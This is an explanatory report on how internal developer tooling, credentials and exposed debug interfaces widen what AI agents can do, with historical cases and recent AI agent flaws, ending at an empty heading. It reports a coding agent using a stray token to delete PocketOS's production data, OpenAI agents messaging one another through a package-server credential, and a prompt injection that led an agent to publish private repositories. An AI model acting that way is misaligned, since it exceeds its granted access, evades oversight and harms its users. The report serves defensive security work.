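# How Internal Tooling Becomes Part of What an AI Agent Can Do

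## What is an AI agent's action surface, and what is scaffolding?

An AI agent is a system in which a large language model selects actions and ordinary software carries them out. Companies use agents to write and test code, answer customers, query databases and manage cloud servers. Every agent runs inside tooling that developers built for their own work, such as isolated machines for running commands, servers that supply software packages, consoles for tracing faults, and test accounts and passwords. Developers often protect this tooling lightly because they expect only colleagues to reach it. A security problem arises when they are wrong. A stranger may connect to the tooling from the internet or plant instructions in text that the agent reads. The agent may also find the tooling on its own during an ordinary task.

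### One tool call from start to finish

The model at the centre of an agent takes in text and outputs text. On its own, it has no memory between calls and cannot execute anything, according to Hugging Face's glossary for agent builders, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). The harness is the program that passes the model's tool calls to software and returns the results. A tool is an operation that a developer has described to the model, such as reading a file or searching a database.

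Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to summarise the open issues (bug reports and requests) of one project on GitHub, a site where programmers store code in repositories. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use the Claude models, describes what happens next. The harness sends the model the programmer's request and a list of tools, each with a schema, a formal statement of the inputs the tool accepts. The model replies with a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments, in this case the name of the repository. The harness runs the operation and sends the output back to the model along with the whole conversation so far. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool request. The model "never runs anything on its own", in Anthropic's words, and it receives only a tool's schema and results, so it cannot see the code that determines what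 a call does.

Often the harness passes the call to an MCP server instead of contacting GitHub itself. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. The server can run on the same machine or remotely, and according to the MCP documentation, the agent's application opens a separate client for each server. The client requests a machine-readable list of the server's tools and can then call any of them. The MCP specification allows this list to change over time and to vary with the caller's authorization, so two agents using the same server can receive different lists.

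The MCP server needs a credential to act on GitHub, which is a password, key or token that gives its holder certain rights. GitHub checks whether the token permits the operation, and this check doesn't depend on what the programmer typed.

If the next task is to run the project's tests, the harness starts the commands in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that limits what they can touch. For example, OpenAI gave each run in its research environment its own container with a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer, and controlled the container's network connections separately. A sandbox like this is a working computer, and how well it limits the commands depends on which connections its operators leave open.

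Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) observe in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that four parties may be involved in a single tool call: the actor that chooses the action, the user who requested the task, the runtime that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request. Each can work correctly without information about what the others allow, which is one reason why there may be no one who knows everything the agent can do.

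### Harness and scaffolding

Engineers have not settled on what to call the software around a model. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) recounts that "scaffold" first meant what developers assemble before the model runs, such as its standing instructions and tool definitions. "Harness" then became a common name for all the software around the model. Some authors still use "scaffold" for what is built beforehand and "harness" for the program that runs it, but harnesses rebuild the scaffold's contents while they run, so the distinction does not hold in practice.

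*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) gives the strictest definition. It requires a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface through which the model observes and changes its environment; management of what enters the model's context; and at least one control that works whether or not the model follows instructions. All four must operate during the task, which excludes the evaluation harness, a program that runs an agent through set tasks and scores the result. The fourth condition suits a definition of good engineering better than a survey of risk, because a program that passes on every call with no controls would fail de Macedo's test but still give a model access to everything the program connects to.

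For security, it is useful to define scaffolding broadly, as everything built around a model to run, test, debug and operate it, including the harness. A password in a forgotten test script gives the same access as one in the harness, so a narrower definition would leave out the parts that people overlook. Hugging Face records a similarly broad usage, in which "scaffold" covers any infrastructure that the harness relies on.

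| Kind of scaffolding | Whom developers built it for | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The team that builds the agent | Pass tool calls to software and return results |
| Sandbox | The team that operates the agent | Confine the commands that the agent runs |
| Package server | Programs inside the sandbox | Supply software without direct contact with public sites |
| Web cache | Researchers whose tasks need web pages | Fetch internet content under central rules |
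| MCP server | Agents and their users | Offer a described set of tools |
| Grader or evaluation harness | Researchers | Run set tasks and score the results |
| Debug or admin interface | Developers and operators on duty | Inspect or change a running system |
| Management API | Scripts and automatic build systems | Create, alter and delete servers and data |
| Test credentials | Developers and automated tests | Log in without a person present |

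A debug or admin interface is a way into a system for its developers or operators, such as a console, a diagnostic page or a management API (a set of commands that other programs can send). Agents have a legitimate need for some of the items in the table but not others, and even those needs are narrow. For example, an agent may need the package server to install a library, but the same server also stores files and accounts and accepts administrative commands.

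### The action surface

Access-control research offers a precise way to write down what an agent can do. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, represent a permission as a pair: an operation and the resource on which it acts. Reading the issues of one repository is one pair, and deleting that repository is another. They then define an agent's effective authority at time *t*. It contains every such pair that the agent can bring about at that moment, either by its own calls or by way of a credential or tool server within its reach. In symbols:

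*A*(*t*) = {(*o*, *r*) : the agent can cause operation *o* on resource *r* at time *t*}

An agent's action surface at a given time is every operation it can cause on any resource, either directly or through the credentials, networks and services it can reach. This includes operations that another program performs because of something the agent did, whether or not anyone gave the agent permission for them. The surface can shrink when a token expires and grow when someone adds a server to the internal network.

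The GitHub assistant shows how large the set can grow. To summarise the issues of one repository, the agent needs two read-only tools on that repository. If the user logs in with an older type of GitHub token that covers all repositories, the agent can use about 40 tools, 16 of them able to write, in every repository the user can access. In Parkinson and colleagues' worked example, the user has 50 repositories. Forty operations on each would make about 2,000 pairs of operation and repository, of which the task needs two. This figure is rough because one tool can bundle several operations. Least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the rights its task needs, would require a much narrower token. But the next task may be to repair a failing build, and the agent has to write code to do that.

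*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 MCP tools, follows a different tradition and defines an agent's "action space" by its tools alone. This definition is useful for comparing thousands of products, because anyone can collect and count published tools. It is less useful for a single deployment, where one tool such as "run a command" or "click the mouse" can stand for thousands of pairs. The study finds that such general-purpose tools widen the action space most, but how far they widen it depends on the machine, network and credentials around them, which a tool's description doesn't include.

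### Four sets that people confuse

When a developer is asked what an agent can do, the answer may describe any of four sets.

**Declared tools** are the tools the developer tells the model it has, and the harness holds the list of them. A coding assistant's list might have two entries, one to list issues and one to read them. The list can differ from what the agent is able to do. A declared tool fails if the token behind it lacks the necessary right, and the token may also permit many actions that no declared tool covers.

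**What the agent's credentials permit.** A credential's settings determine what an agent can do with it, whatever the person who created it intended. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production data of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. *AI agent deletes data*, a heise online article based on the account of PocketOS's chief executive, Jer Crane, reports that the agent was working in a test environment when it met a mismatch between credentials. It found a token in an unrelated place and used it to delete a storage volume. Crane wrote that the company had created the token only to add and remove web domains. Abdelwahab of Railway, the hosting provider, confirmed in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token covered everything in the customer's Railway account. Railway later recovered the data.

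**What the agent can reach through other services.** Suppose a coding assistant can save files to a repository but has no access to the company's website. Whenever the repository changes, an automatic pipeline builds the site and publishes it with its own credentials. The assistant can therefore alter the website by saving a file. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a coding agent triggers build pipelines and effects in the cloud within a single workflow. Pipelines often have more permissions than they need; Parkinson and colleagues cite a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows did. An agent also inherits access from where it runs, which *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) calls "ambient authority". This includes keys stored in the environment's settings and connections to internal services.

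An agent's action surface can include more than people have seen the agent do. Six months of logs might show the assistant only reading issues. Each logged action proves that the corresponding pair was in the action surface at that moment, but the absence of an action proves little, because perhaps no task called for it. Even conventional accounts can leave most of their permissions unused. A vendor's analysis of several clouds, which Parkinson and colleagues also cite, found that identities used only 1% of their permissions.

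None of the four is the action surface, because what each one adds depends on the others. A powerful token adds nothing if the sandbox blocks every connection to the service that accepts it, and a harmless-looking tool adds a great deal if a pipeline acts on its output. Parkinson and colleagues run into the same difficulty with their proposal to have one component issue all credentials. That component can measure only the authority it has issued, so it misses tokens that tool servers retain and "confused deputies", trusted programs that use their own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. They call sound accounting for authority an open research question, so it is uncertain how much of the action surface anyone can compute.

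### Drift in two directions

Drift occurs when an interface that developers built for themselves becomes usable by others without anyone deciding that it should. It occurs in two directions.

Reach from outside means a stranger can use an agent's tools or scaffolding. Developers generally intend MCP servers for their own machine or a trusted network, and the protocol does not require a login. *MCP Servers on the Internet*, a survey by the internet-scanning company Censys, nevertheless counted 12,520 such services open to the public on 28 April 2026. Of these, 687 advertised control over the underlying system, such as running commands. Censys read the servers' tool lists without running any of the tools, so the figures describe declared tools. Some of the servers may be decoys or have nothing valuable behind them.

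Reach by the agent means that the agent can use scaffolding that developers built for someone or something else. The interface in the PocketOS case was built for build pipelines and deployment scripts, and it processed the agent's request as it would have processed theirs. Railway's dashboard, which people use, allowed 48 hours to undo the same deletion, but the interface for scripts deleted immediately. This kind of reach doesn't require a software flaw or a stray token. In May 2026, agents at OpenAI left messages for one another using the package-server credential they had been given for installing software.

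The same interface can become usable by both an agent and strangers, often because it lacks a single check that would stop both. For example, a server without a login is protected only by its place in the network, since anyone who can connect to it can use it. If operators put the agent's sandbox on the same internal network, the agent can use the server. If someone later moves the server to a cloud machine with a public address, strangers can use it too, even though the server's code hasn't changed in either case.

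The two directions can also combine. Parkinson and colleagues describe a reported attack in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. The attacker didn't need a token because the agent's token gave it access to all the repositories.

A model that can't finish a task one way can search files and networks for another. Any interface it finds there becomes an option, whether or not anyone listed it. A conventional program, by contrast, calls only the interfaces its programmers wrote into it, so a forgotten console nearby stays idle until a person looks for it.

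## What does the history of exposed debug and admin interfaces show?

Strangers were using interfaces meant for developers decades before AI agents existed. In the best-documented cases they hardly had to break anything, because the interface worked for them just as it was designed to work for testers and administrators. Usually a vendor had shipped it open, or someone had opened it for convenience and never closed it.

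### Sendmail's debug command, 1988

Sendmail is a program that routes and delivers email. In 1988 it ran on most computers that used Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system. It accepted connections from mail programs on other machines, so anyone on the internet could reach it. According to *The Internet Worm* (Spafford, 1989), sendmail's DEBUG command let testers check that mail was arriving at a site and run programs that displayed the state of the mail system, without sending a message or logging in separately. In debug mode, anyone connected could therefore give sendmail a command to run in place of a recipient's address.

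Sendmail was hard to configure for local conditions, so administrators often used its debug option. Many administrators and vendors left it on. *Sendmail Debug Mode*, part of an MIT analysis of the worm, recounts that several sources had told Berkeley during the 4.2BSD release of its Unix that the option was on by default. The next release, 4.3BSD, still had it on, as did the versions that Sun Microsystems sold.

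The Morris worm, a self-copying program named after its author, began to spread on the evening of 2 November 1988. It used the debug command to make a remote machine compile and start a small program, which then fetched the rest of the worm. It also got in through a memory error in a program that gave out information about users, by guessing passwords, and through logins that machines accepted from one another without a password. It could infect only two families of computers, but it reached thousands of machines and overloaded many of them by infecting them repeatedly. Because the worm spread in several ways, the debug command can't account for all the damage.

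By 5 a.m. the next day, a group at Berkeley had found interim steps to halt the worm, including a patch for sendmail. Researchers at Purdue University had another method by that evening. Many sites had meanwhile disconnected their mail, which also cut them off from the repair instructions. According to the MIT analysis, some critical messages arrived as much as twenty hours late.

Ultrix, another vendor's version of Unix, shipped with the option off. A test version of the next Ultrix release had it on, but the vendor disabled it before shipping. MIT's Project Athena and some other sites had switched it off themselves. According to the MIT analysis, probably few sites that had only the compiled program, without the source code, were able to do the same.

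### Spring Boot Actuator, 2014 to 2026

Spring Boot is a popular framework for building web applications in Java. Its Actuator module adds web addresses, or endpoints, that let developers monitor and adjust a running application. One endpoint shows whether the application is healthy, and others list its settings, change its logging or shut it down. The heap dump endpoint returns a copy of the application's memory, which developers use to trace memory faults. The copy often contains database passwords and keys for other services, because the application has to hold them in memory to use them.

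Spring closed these endpoints in stages. GitHub's code-check documentation, *Exposed Spring Boot actuators in configuration file*, lists versions 1.0 to 1.4 as open by default. In version 1.5, from 2017, Spring required a login with a special role for the sensitive endpoints. According to the *Endpoints* chapter of Spring's manual, version 2 exposed only the health and information endpoints over the web by default. According to the chapter's current edition, only the health endpoint is now exposed by default, and a developer who exposes the heap dump endpoint must separately permit access to it. luvstudy's Korean translation of the release notes dates this requirement to version 3.5, which Spring released in May 2025 (Spring, 2025).

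A single line in an application's configuration file still reopens nearly everything else, though applications that use Spring's own security component need a further change to let anonymous visitors in. The manual strongly recommends securing the endpoints of any public application, but it also suggests the configuration line to teams that deploy "behind a firewall" and don't want to require a login. The manual for version 1.5 did the same with an earlier setting. A team that follows this suggestion has only the firewall for protection, and loses it if the application moves to a public address.

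Endpoints can also be exposed by accident. Wiz's *Under the Radar*, a cloud security company's survey of its customers' systems, describes developers who turn off protections in a test environment to diagnose a fault. The setting then reaches production unnoticed with the rest of the configuration. This is a clear case of drift, since the developer meant to open the endpoint only to colleagues.

The best-known victim is TeleMessage, which sold a modified version of the messaging app Signal that archived users' messages. Its customers included US government agencies. In early May 2025, a few days after a photograph showed national security advisor Mike Waltz using the app, an intruder found that the heap dump endpoint on the company's archive server required no login. *How the knock-off Signal app used by Trump officials got hacked in 20 minutes* (Lee, 2025) reports that each request returned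 about 150 megabytes of the server's memory. 404 Media reported in *The Signal Clone the Trump Admin Uses Was Hacked* that the stolen data included the contents of some direct messages and group chats. A second intruder followed within about a day, according to Lee's *DDoSecrets publishes 410 GB of heap dumps, hacked from TeleMessage's archive server*. TeleMessage ended the exposure by taking the whole service down.

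It is less clear why the endpoint was open. GCVE (2025), a public database of security flaws, lists the case as an insecure default, but Spring had closed that default eight years earlier. h0wdy (2025) also noticed this discrepancy in *Checking the Scope of CVE-2025-48927*. TeleMessage may have been running very old software that predated the change, which would show that an insecure default can stay in use for years after it is corrected. Or someone may have opened the endpoint in a newer version, which would show how easily a developer can undo a secure default.

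Wiz found Actuator in about 60% of the cloud environments it examined. Of these, 11% had an instance reachable from the internet, and in 24% of those, a reachable instance was misconfigured. That is about 1.6% of all the environments examined. Among the reachable instances, 2.3% exposed heap dumps without a login and 4% exposed the application's settings. Wiz's customers are not a random sample, and Wiz sells a product that detects this fault, but the figures suggest that most reachable instances keep their most sensitive endpoints closed.

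Attackers have kept looking for interfaces that remain exposed. In July 2026, Ullrich recorded requests for heap dumps at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks across the internet (*Java Spring Boot "heapdump" scans*, 2026). The requests went to an unusual address and carried a common default username and password. Ullrich infers that the attacker expected to need a login and hoped the password was weak.

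A programming error can also expose endpoints that are closed by default. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-40976* describes a flaw in Spring Boot 4.0.0 to 4.0.5 that left all endpoints open in applications with a particular combination of components. The flaw affected only applications that relied on the framework's default web security and had no security configuration of their own.

### Hadoop and the 2022 internet scan

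In *No Keys to the Kingdom Required*, a study for the Internet Measurement Conference, Karl, Musch and colleagues (2022) measured how common open interfaces are and how quickly attackers find them, which individual cases can't show. They examined what they call missing authentication vulnerabilities, in which an administrative interface that can run code or change a system requires no login. An attacker who finds one uses its normal functions, so updating the software doesn't help because there is no bug to fix.

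The study covered 25 popular open-source products, five from each of five categories: systems that build and test software automatically, website managers, cluster managers, programming notebooks and control panels. Eighteen could expose such an interface. Nine of those did so by default, four had done so by default in older versions, and the other five were easy to misconfigure.

A scan on 3 June 2021 covered about 3.5 billion internet addresses in 22 hours. The software looked for open connections on 12 ports (numbered entry points on a computer), compared the replies with about 90 text patterns typical of the 18 products, and then checked whether the sensitive functions were available without a login. The check only read pages and ran no commands. Of about 2.5 million hosts running one of the products, 4,221 (fewer than one in 500) were open, and a stranger could have run code on any of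 them.

The researchers rechecked the open hosts every three hours for four weeks, and more than half were still open at the end. Another 43% had gone offline or behind a firewall. Only 139 hosts, about 3%, stayed online and began requiring a login, and the owners may not have secured all of these themselves. A new website manager usually lets its first visitor set the administrator's password, so an attacker may have completed some of the installations and locked everyone else out.

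The researchers also set up one honeypot, a deliberately vulnerable machine that records what intruders do, for each of the 18 products. In four weeks they counted 2,195 attacks from 160 addresses, on 7 of the products. Five attackers made about two thirds of the attacks.

Apache Hadoop drew 1,921 of them. Companies use Hadoop to spread large data-processing jobs across a cluster of machines, and engineers submit those jobs through its management API. By default the API required no login, and the researchers found no prominent warning about this. Anyone who could connect to the API could run a program of their choice on the cluster. Many administrative tools of this kind date from a time when developers expected them to run on a private network or a single machine, and companies later moved them to the cloud.

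The first attack on the Hadoop honeypot came within an hour, and on average another followed every 20 minutes. In the sample of compromised machines the researchers examined, most intruders had installed cryptocurrency miners. One of these programs shut down competing miners and was set to restart after a reboot. The researchers monitored the honeypot and ended each intrusion by shutting the machine down and restoring a clean copy. Real clusters did not have this monitoring, and 556 of the 923 Hadoop hosts in the scan were open.

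The researchers then ran two leading commercial security scanners against all 18 honeypots. One scanner reported five of the open interfaces as vulnerabilities, and the other reported three. Docker and Consul were the only two that both reported. Attackers broke into several honeypots while the slower scanner was still running.

### CWE-489 and the limits of counting flaws

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue of the types of mistakes behind security flaws. Its entry 489, "Active Debug Code", covers products released with debugging code still enabled, and sendmail's debug command fits that description. GCVE's *CWE-489 Active Debug Code* lists 175 known flaws of this type, ranging from serious to annoying. In one from September 2025, test code in a production build for Google's Pixel phones could give extra privileges to a person with physical access. In another, a command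 meant only for developers of a small tool called Fuji could delete part of a computer's system manuals without any attacker being involved.

In a case recorded in May 2026, a convenience for developers overrode a safety setting. The web server Algernon has a mode for quick demonstrations, in which a developer starts it with a single file. This mode also switched on debugging, so when a page failed, the server sent the visitor the failing file's source code, including any passwords written in it. Algernon has a separate option for production use that should turn debugging off, but for several file types it left the server in debug mode.

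By comparison, GCVE's *CWE-306 Missing Authentication for Critical Function* lists 5,005 flaws, almost 29 times as many. Leftover debug code may be more common than these counts suggest, because the same exposure can fall under several headings. GCVE files TeleMessage's heap dump under neither of these two. Such databases also mainly record faults in products, so there is often nothing to record when a customer opens an interface through an ordinary setting. Karl and colleagues note that missing authentication usually gets no entry of its own, because vendors regard it as a missing feature.

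Sometimes a vendor passes an exposure on to its customers. GitLab's *Zipkin Server vulnerable to Insecure Resource Initialization through its /heapdump endpoint* reports that Zipkin, a tool developers use to trace requests through a system, had a problem similar to TeleMessage's. Zipkin includes Spring Boot Actuator, so a company that installs Zipkin may be running Actuator without having chosen it.

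### BOD 23-02, a rule with a deadline

In June 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued *BOD 23-02*, a binding order to civilian federal agencies on networked management interfaces. It defines these as dedicated device interfaces that are accessible over a network and meant exclusively for authorized users to do administrative work. The order covers routers, switches, firewalls, proxies and similar equipment, as well as the separate interfaces administrators use to control servers remotely.

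When CISA reports an exposed interface, or an agency discovers one, the agency has 14 days to act. It can restrict the interface to an internal network or, as CISA prefers, put a separate access check in front of it. According to the guidance accompanying the order, the check should be separate from the device so that it still works if the interface has a flaw. The defect in Spring Boot 4.0 illustrates why, because the software that needed protection was also providing it.

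CISA scans for exposed interfaces itself, so enforcement doesn't depend on agencies noticing their own mistakes. Agencies don't have to submit an inventory of their interfaces, although CISA expects them to keep one. The order excludes web applications, as well as the portals and APIs that customers use to manage cloud services. Spring's endpoints would therefore usually fall outside it, as would an interface like the one the coding agent used to delete PocketOS's data.

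*Experts found hundreds of devices within federal networks having internet-exposed management interfaces* (Paganini, 2023) gives some evidence of how much the order had to correct. It reports on a Censys survey of more than 50 federal organizations and sub-organizations, which found hundreds of devices with exposed management interfaces among roughly 1,300 hosts accessible online. Paganini calls these devices non-compliant, but the article appeared two weeks after the order, and each device's deadline runs from its notification or discovery. The figure is better read as a baseline, and a second survey would be needed to tell whether the order worked.

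### Do secure defaults reduce exposure more than advice does?

Karl and colleagues conclude that users rarely change defaults, even for critical security settings, and that all administrative software should require a login from the start. Grouping their counts by default setting is one way to test this.

| Default setting | Products | Hosts found | Open hosts | Share open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
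| No login | GoCD, Docker, Hadoop, Nomad, Zeppelin, Polynote | 4,675 | 2,068 | 44% |
| No login in old versions, closed later | Jenkins, Jupyter Notebook, Adminer | 18,610 | 396 | 2.1% |
| Closed | Kubernetes, Consul, JupyterLab, Ajenti, phpMyAdmin | 903,311 | 1,134 | 0.13% |
| Open only during installation | WordPress, Grav, Joomla, Drupal | 1,580,930 | 623 | 0.04% |

The six products in the first row made up less than 0.2% of the hosts but about half of the open ones. The pattern also holds among similar products, though the gap varies greatly. Among cluster managers, 59% to 74% of hosts were open for the three products that shipped without a login, compared with 0.1% for Kubernetes and 2% for Consul. The gap was much smaller among notebooks, with 7.9% of hosts open for Zeppelin, which shipped open, and 3.9% for JupyterLab, which shipped closed. Among build systems, 6.1% of hosts were open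 for GoCD and 3.3% for Jenkins, which changed its default in 2016.

These percentages probably overstate the effect of the default. The scan could count only hosts that answered from the public internet. Administrators who are careful with Docker may keep it off the internet altogether, which would leave mainly careless ones in the sample. The researchers caution that even a widely used product can be rare in the scan if people seldom expose it. The data support the direction of the effect, but they can't show how many exposures a vendor would prevent by changing a default.

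A change of default within one product is a better test, since the product and many of its users stay the same. Jupyter Notebook began to require a password by default in December 2016. Karl and colleagues call the change effective but slow, and write that very old versions made up less than 5% of notebook servers but 80% of the open ones. They also report that most open notebooks ran releases from slightly after the change. Both statements can be true only if "very old" includes those later releases, in which case the owners of many open notebooks had removed the password themselves.

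The researchers found a likely reason. The update locked many people out of notebooks they had used for years. The accepted answer to a question about this on the programming site Stack Overflow, with more than 80,000 views, called removing the password "very unsafe" and then explained how to do it. People who have built habits around an old default can therefore resist a new one, and a warning next to the instructions for undoing it may not stop them.

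Evidence on whether warnings work is weaker still. Nomad's documentation prominently warned that the product was not secure by default, yet 59% of its exposed hosts were open, about the same as the 60% for Hadoop, which had no such warning. GoCD, which told users to set up a login early, did slightly better than Zeppelin, which didn't, but the two products do different jobs. All eight Polynote servers in the scan were open despite a warning on the download page, but that warning may have persuaded hundreds of other users to keep their servers off the internet, where the scan would have missed them. Karl and colleagues therefore reasonably call the data on warnings inconclusive. Many people stay exposed after receiving advice, but nobody has shown that the advice fails.

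The older cases are consistent with the argument for defaults but do not prove it. Sendmail's debug option stayed on despite reports to Berkeley, while Ultrix users were safe from that route without having to do anything. But no one compared infection rates between sites that differed only in this setting, and there is no survey of Spring Boot from before the change to compare with Wiz's figures.

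Closed defaults still leave many interfaces exposed. More than a quarter of the open hosts in the 2021 scan ran products that are closed by default, mostly because Kubernetes and phpMyAdmin are so common that even a tiny exposed share of their installations amounts to hundreds of machines. The default also made little difference to how long an interface stayed open. The number of open hosts fell faster on the first day for products that shipped open, but after that both groups declined at roughly the same rate.

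### Interfaces that scanners do not recognise

Almost every number in this record comes from someone scanning for software they already knew about. Karl and colleagues searched for 18 named products on common and default ports. They missed servers on other ports and many sites that share an address, so they describe their total as a lower bound. Counts of a single product can also differ widely depending on the method. Wiz cites a figure of about 92,000 endpoints running Actuator from the search engine Shodan, while h0wdy could identify only 334 addresses by combining Shodan with Censys.

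Attackers who scan in bulk have a similar bias toward widely used software. Ullrich (2024), in *Development Features Enabled in Prodcution*, lists pages they were trying on a single day. All were standard parts of such software, such as the Apache web server's status page, a debugging extension for the Laravel framework and a testing tool for the PHP language. An attacker can try the same address on millions of machines, but this is worthwhile only if many of them run the same product.

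All of these counts would miss a console that one company wrote for its own engineers, because it has no well-known address and matches no scanner's patterns. They would also miss any interface that is reachable only from inside a company's network. The low totals are therefore not evidence that home-made tooling is safer. Such tooling may attract fewer bulk scans, but the TeleMessage intruder targeted a single company, used a program that searches a site for publicly available pages, and found the heap dump in about 20 minutes.

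## How does an interface meant for developers become reachable by strangers?

Sendmail, Spring Boot and Hadoop are tools for running mail, websites and large data jobs. Since 2025, researchers have found the same kind of exposure in tools for building and running AI agents. Strangers get in by several routes, and fixing one doesn't close the others. For example, if a company puts a password on its debugging console but has published a working key on its website, a stranger can still use the key.

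### A local tool without a login: MCP Inspector

Anthropic's MCP Inspector helps developers test and debug MCP servers. It consists of a page in the developer's browser and a proxy, a program that passes requests between that page and the server under test. The proxy can also start the server, which requires running commands on the developer's computer. Before version 0.14.1, the proxy ran commands for anyone who could connect, because it didn't check whether a request came from the Inspector's own page.

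*Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* (Lumelsky, 2025) reports that the MCP Inspector was supposed to run only on trusted networks, such as the developer's own machine. But the command in the official quickstart instructions started the Inspector with its default settings, which did not require a login. Lumelsky found copies reachable from the internet but does not say how many.

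An easily overlooked setting determines whether a program accepts connections only from the computer it runs on or from every network that computer belongs to, which may include the internet. Durner's *Security Vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Servers* summarises research showing that MCP's official Python toolkit made servers accept connections from every network by default, so a developer could put a server online by leaving the setting alone. The researchers scanned only part of the internet and found 104 exposed servers.

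One researcher reported the Inspector flaw to Anthropic on 26 March 2025, and Lumelsky's company, Oligo Security, reported it again on 18 April. OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source software flaws, dates the public record to 13 June and rates the severity at 9.4 out of 10. Version 0.14.1 changed the proxy to require a session token, a temporary password held by the Inspector's own page. The proxy also began refusing requests from unfamiliar websites. Lumelsky compares the token to the one Jupyter notebooks use.

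*Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 14,353 MCP servers, flagged nearly one in ten for accepting connections from any network, having its login switched off or allowing requests from any website. About 29% of these findings were false alarms, and correcting for them lowers the share to 6.8%. The census found no cases of tool poisoning, a much-discussed attack that hides instructions in a tool's description.

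Developers can also fix such a default only partly. Langflow, a program for building AI workflows, by default logged visitors in automatically with the rights of its most powerful user. Trent (2026), in *MCP as the New Attack Surface*, describes an IBM bulletin about this, published on 28 October 2026. Earlier fixes had made the automatic login expire sooner, but Langflow still issued one to anyone who asked.

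### A proxy that hides where visitors come from: Clawdbot

Clawdbot, later renamed Moltbot and then OpenClaw, is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines and connect to email, calendars and messaging services. The owner's apps and control page communicate with the agent through a program called the gateway. Its developers designed the gateway for local use, and it accepted connections from its own machine without a login.

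Some owners put the gateway behind a reverse proxy, a program that accepts connections from the internet and passes them to another service. *Caught in the Wild* (Fogel and Cohen, 2026) traced the effect in Clawdbot's source code. When a visitor connected to the proxy, the proxy opened a second connection to the gateway. The gateway checked where this second connection came from and, because the address was local, skipped the login. Unless the owner had listed the proxy in a particular setting, the gateway treated every visitor from the internet as the owner.

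The proxy was an intermediary, a trusted program that passes on requests from someone who could not make them directly. It worked correctly, and the gateway's rule was safe as long as nothing stood in front of the gateway. The exposure came from combining the two, so a security review of either program alone could easily have missed it.

A second problem was that the gateway required no password or token from anyone if the owner hadn't set one. Clawdbot's developers fixed both problems on 26 January 2026, after a researcher named O'Reilly reported the one involving proxies. The gateway no longer treats a connection as local if it shows signs of having come through a proxy the owner hasn't approved.

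MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues methods of attack, reports that on 25 January, before the fix, a security researcher found hundreds of Clawdbot control interfaces on the public internet. The researcher could read credentials for connected services in the agent's configuration file. The researcher also got the agent to use its add-on skills by typing requests into the chat window, and obtained full administrator rights inside the container where it ran. Anyone who reached the gateway could therefore do much of what the agent could, including using accounts on other companies' services.

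The number of open gateways is uncertain. Modat's *Moltbot Unmasked* counted 635 accessible control pages in late January. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* tracked growth from about 1,000 instances to more than 21,000 in under a week. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports a later count of 40,214 by the security company SecurityScorecard. But a gateway reachable from the internet may still require a password, and Bitdefender notes that many instances were properly secured.

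Fogel and Cohen set up a decoy gateway, and attackers began probing it within minutes. Some tried to manipulate the model with text, while others bypassed the model and asked the gateway for settings, conversation histories and lists of connected devices. Fogel and Cohen conclude that the attackers had read Clawdbot's source code, and many of the requests did match real functions. But the attempts to run commands called a function that the gateway lacks, and Fogel and Cohen suspect that these attempts came from a general scanning kit aimed at another product. A single address sent 67% of the traffic, so the decoy is better evidence of how fast probing begins than of how many people were doing it.

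Tunnels can cause the same confusion. A tunnel is a service that gives a program on a home or office computer a public web address, but the last stretch of the connection usually starts on that computer. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the security company OX reviewed 15,465 publicly listed MCP servers and found that some ran through consumer tunnels.

### A web page that connects to a local service: Cline Kanban

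Cline is an open-source coding agent. Its Kanban feature is a project board where developers assign tasks to agents and track their progress. The board runs in the browser and communicates with a small server on the developer's computer. The server accepted connections only from that computer, so an outsider could not connect to it directly.

The developer's browser could reach the Kanban server, however, and a browser runs code from every website it visits. Browsers normally limit what a page from one site can do with another site or with a local program. They don't apply the same limits to WebSockets, which are two-way connections that stay open. A program that uses WebSockets therefore has to check which website a request comes from or require a secret available only to its own page. *Cross the Cline* (Layani, 2026) found that the Kanban server did neither, so a website could reach it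 through the developer's browser.

So any website the developer visited while Kanban was running could connect to it unnoticed. The site would receive file paths, task descriptions and the developer's chats with the agent, and would keep receiving updates. It could also stop the agent's tasks or, while a task was running, type into the agent's terminal, and the agent would treat the text as an instruction from its user. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cline Kanban Flaw Lets Websites Hijack AI Coding Agents* adds that Cline by default let its agent run commands without asking for approval, so the developer had no later chance to notice.

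Layani's company, Oasis Security, published the finding on 7 May 2026, after Cline had learned of the flaw and fixed it in version 0.1.66. Neither Layani nor Infosecurity Magazine reports an attack on a real developer. In TechNadu's *How a Cline Vulnerability Exposed a Growing AI Agent Security Gap*, Layani said that the flaw was "built from old parts" and that the new element was the power of the program it exposed. A coding agent can change source code and often has cloud credentials, so an attacker can do more with access to its terminal than with access to most local programs.

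Other tools have made the same mistake as Cline Kanban. Lumelsky showed that a website could reach MCP Inspector in a similar way, even when the Inspector accepted only local connections. MITRE describes an attack on OpenClaw that began with a click on a malicious link. CraftedSignal, a feed of security warnings, lists the same missing check in another Cline product, the Hub dashboard. A firewall at the edge of a company's network doesn't help, because the connection between the browser and the local server never leaves the machine. Internet scans can't detect these services either, so counts of exposed servers leave them out. Layani advises companies to list every AI tool that accepts connections on a developer's computer and to test whether each one checks where those connections come from.

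### An old credential that gains new powers: Google's API keys

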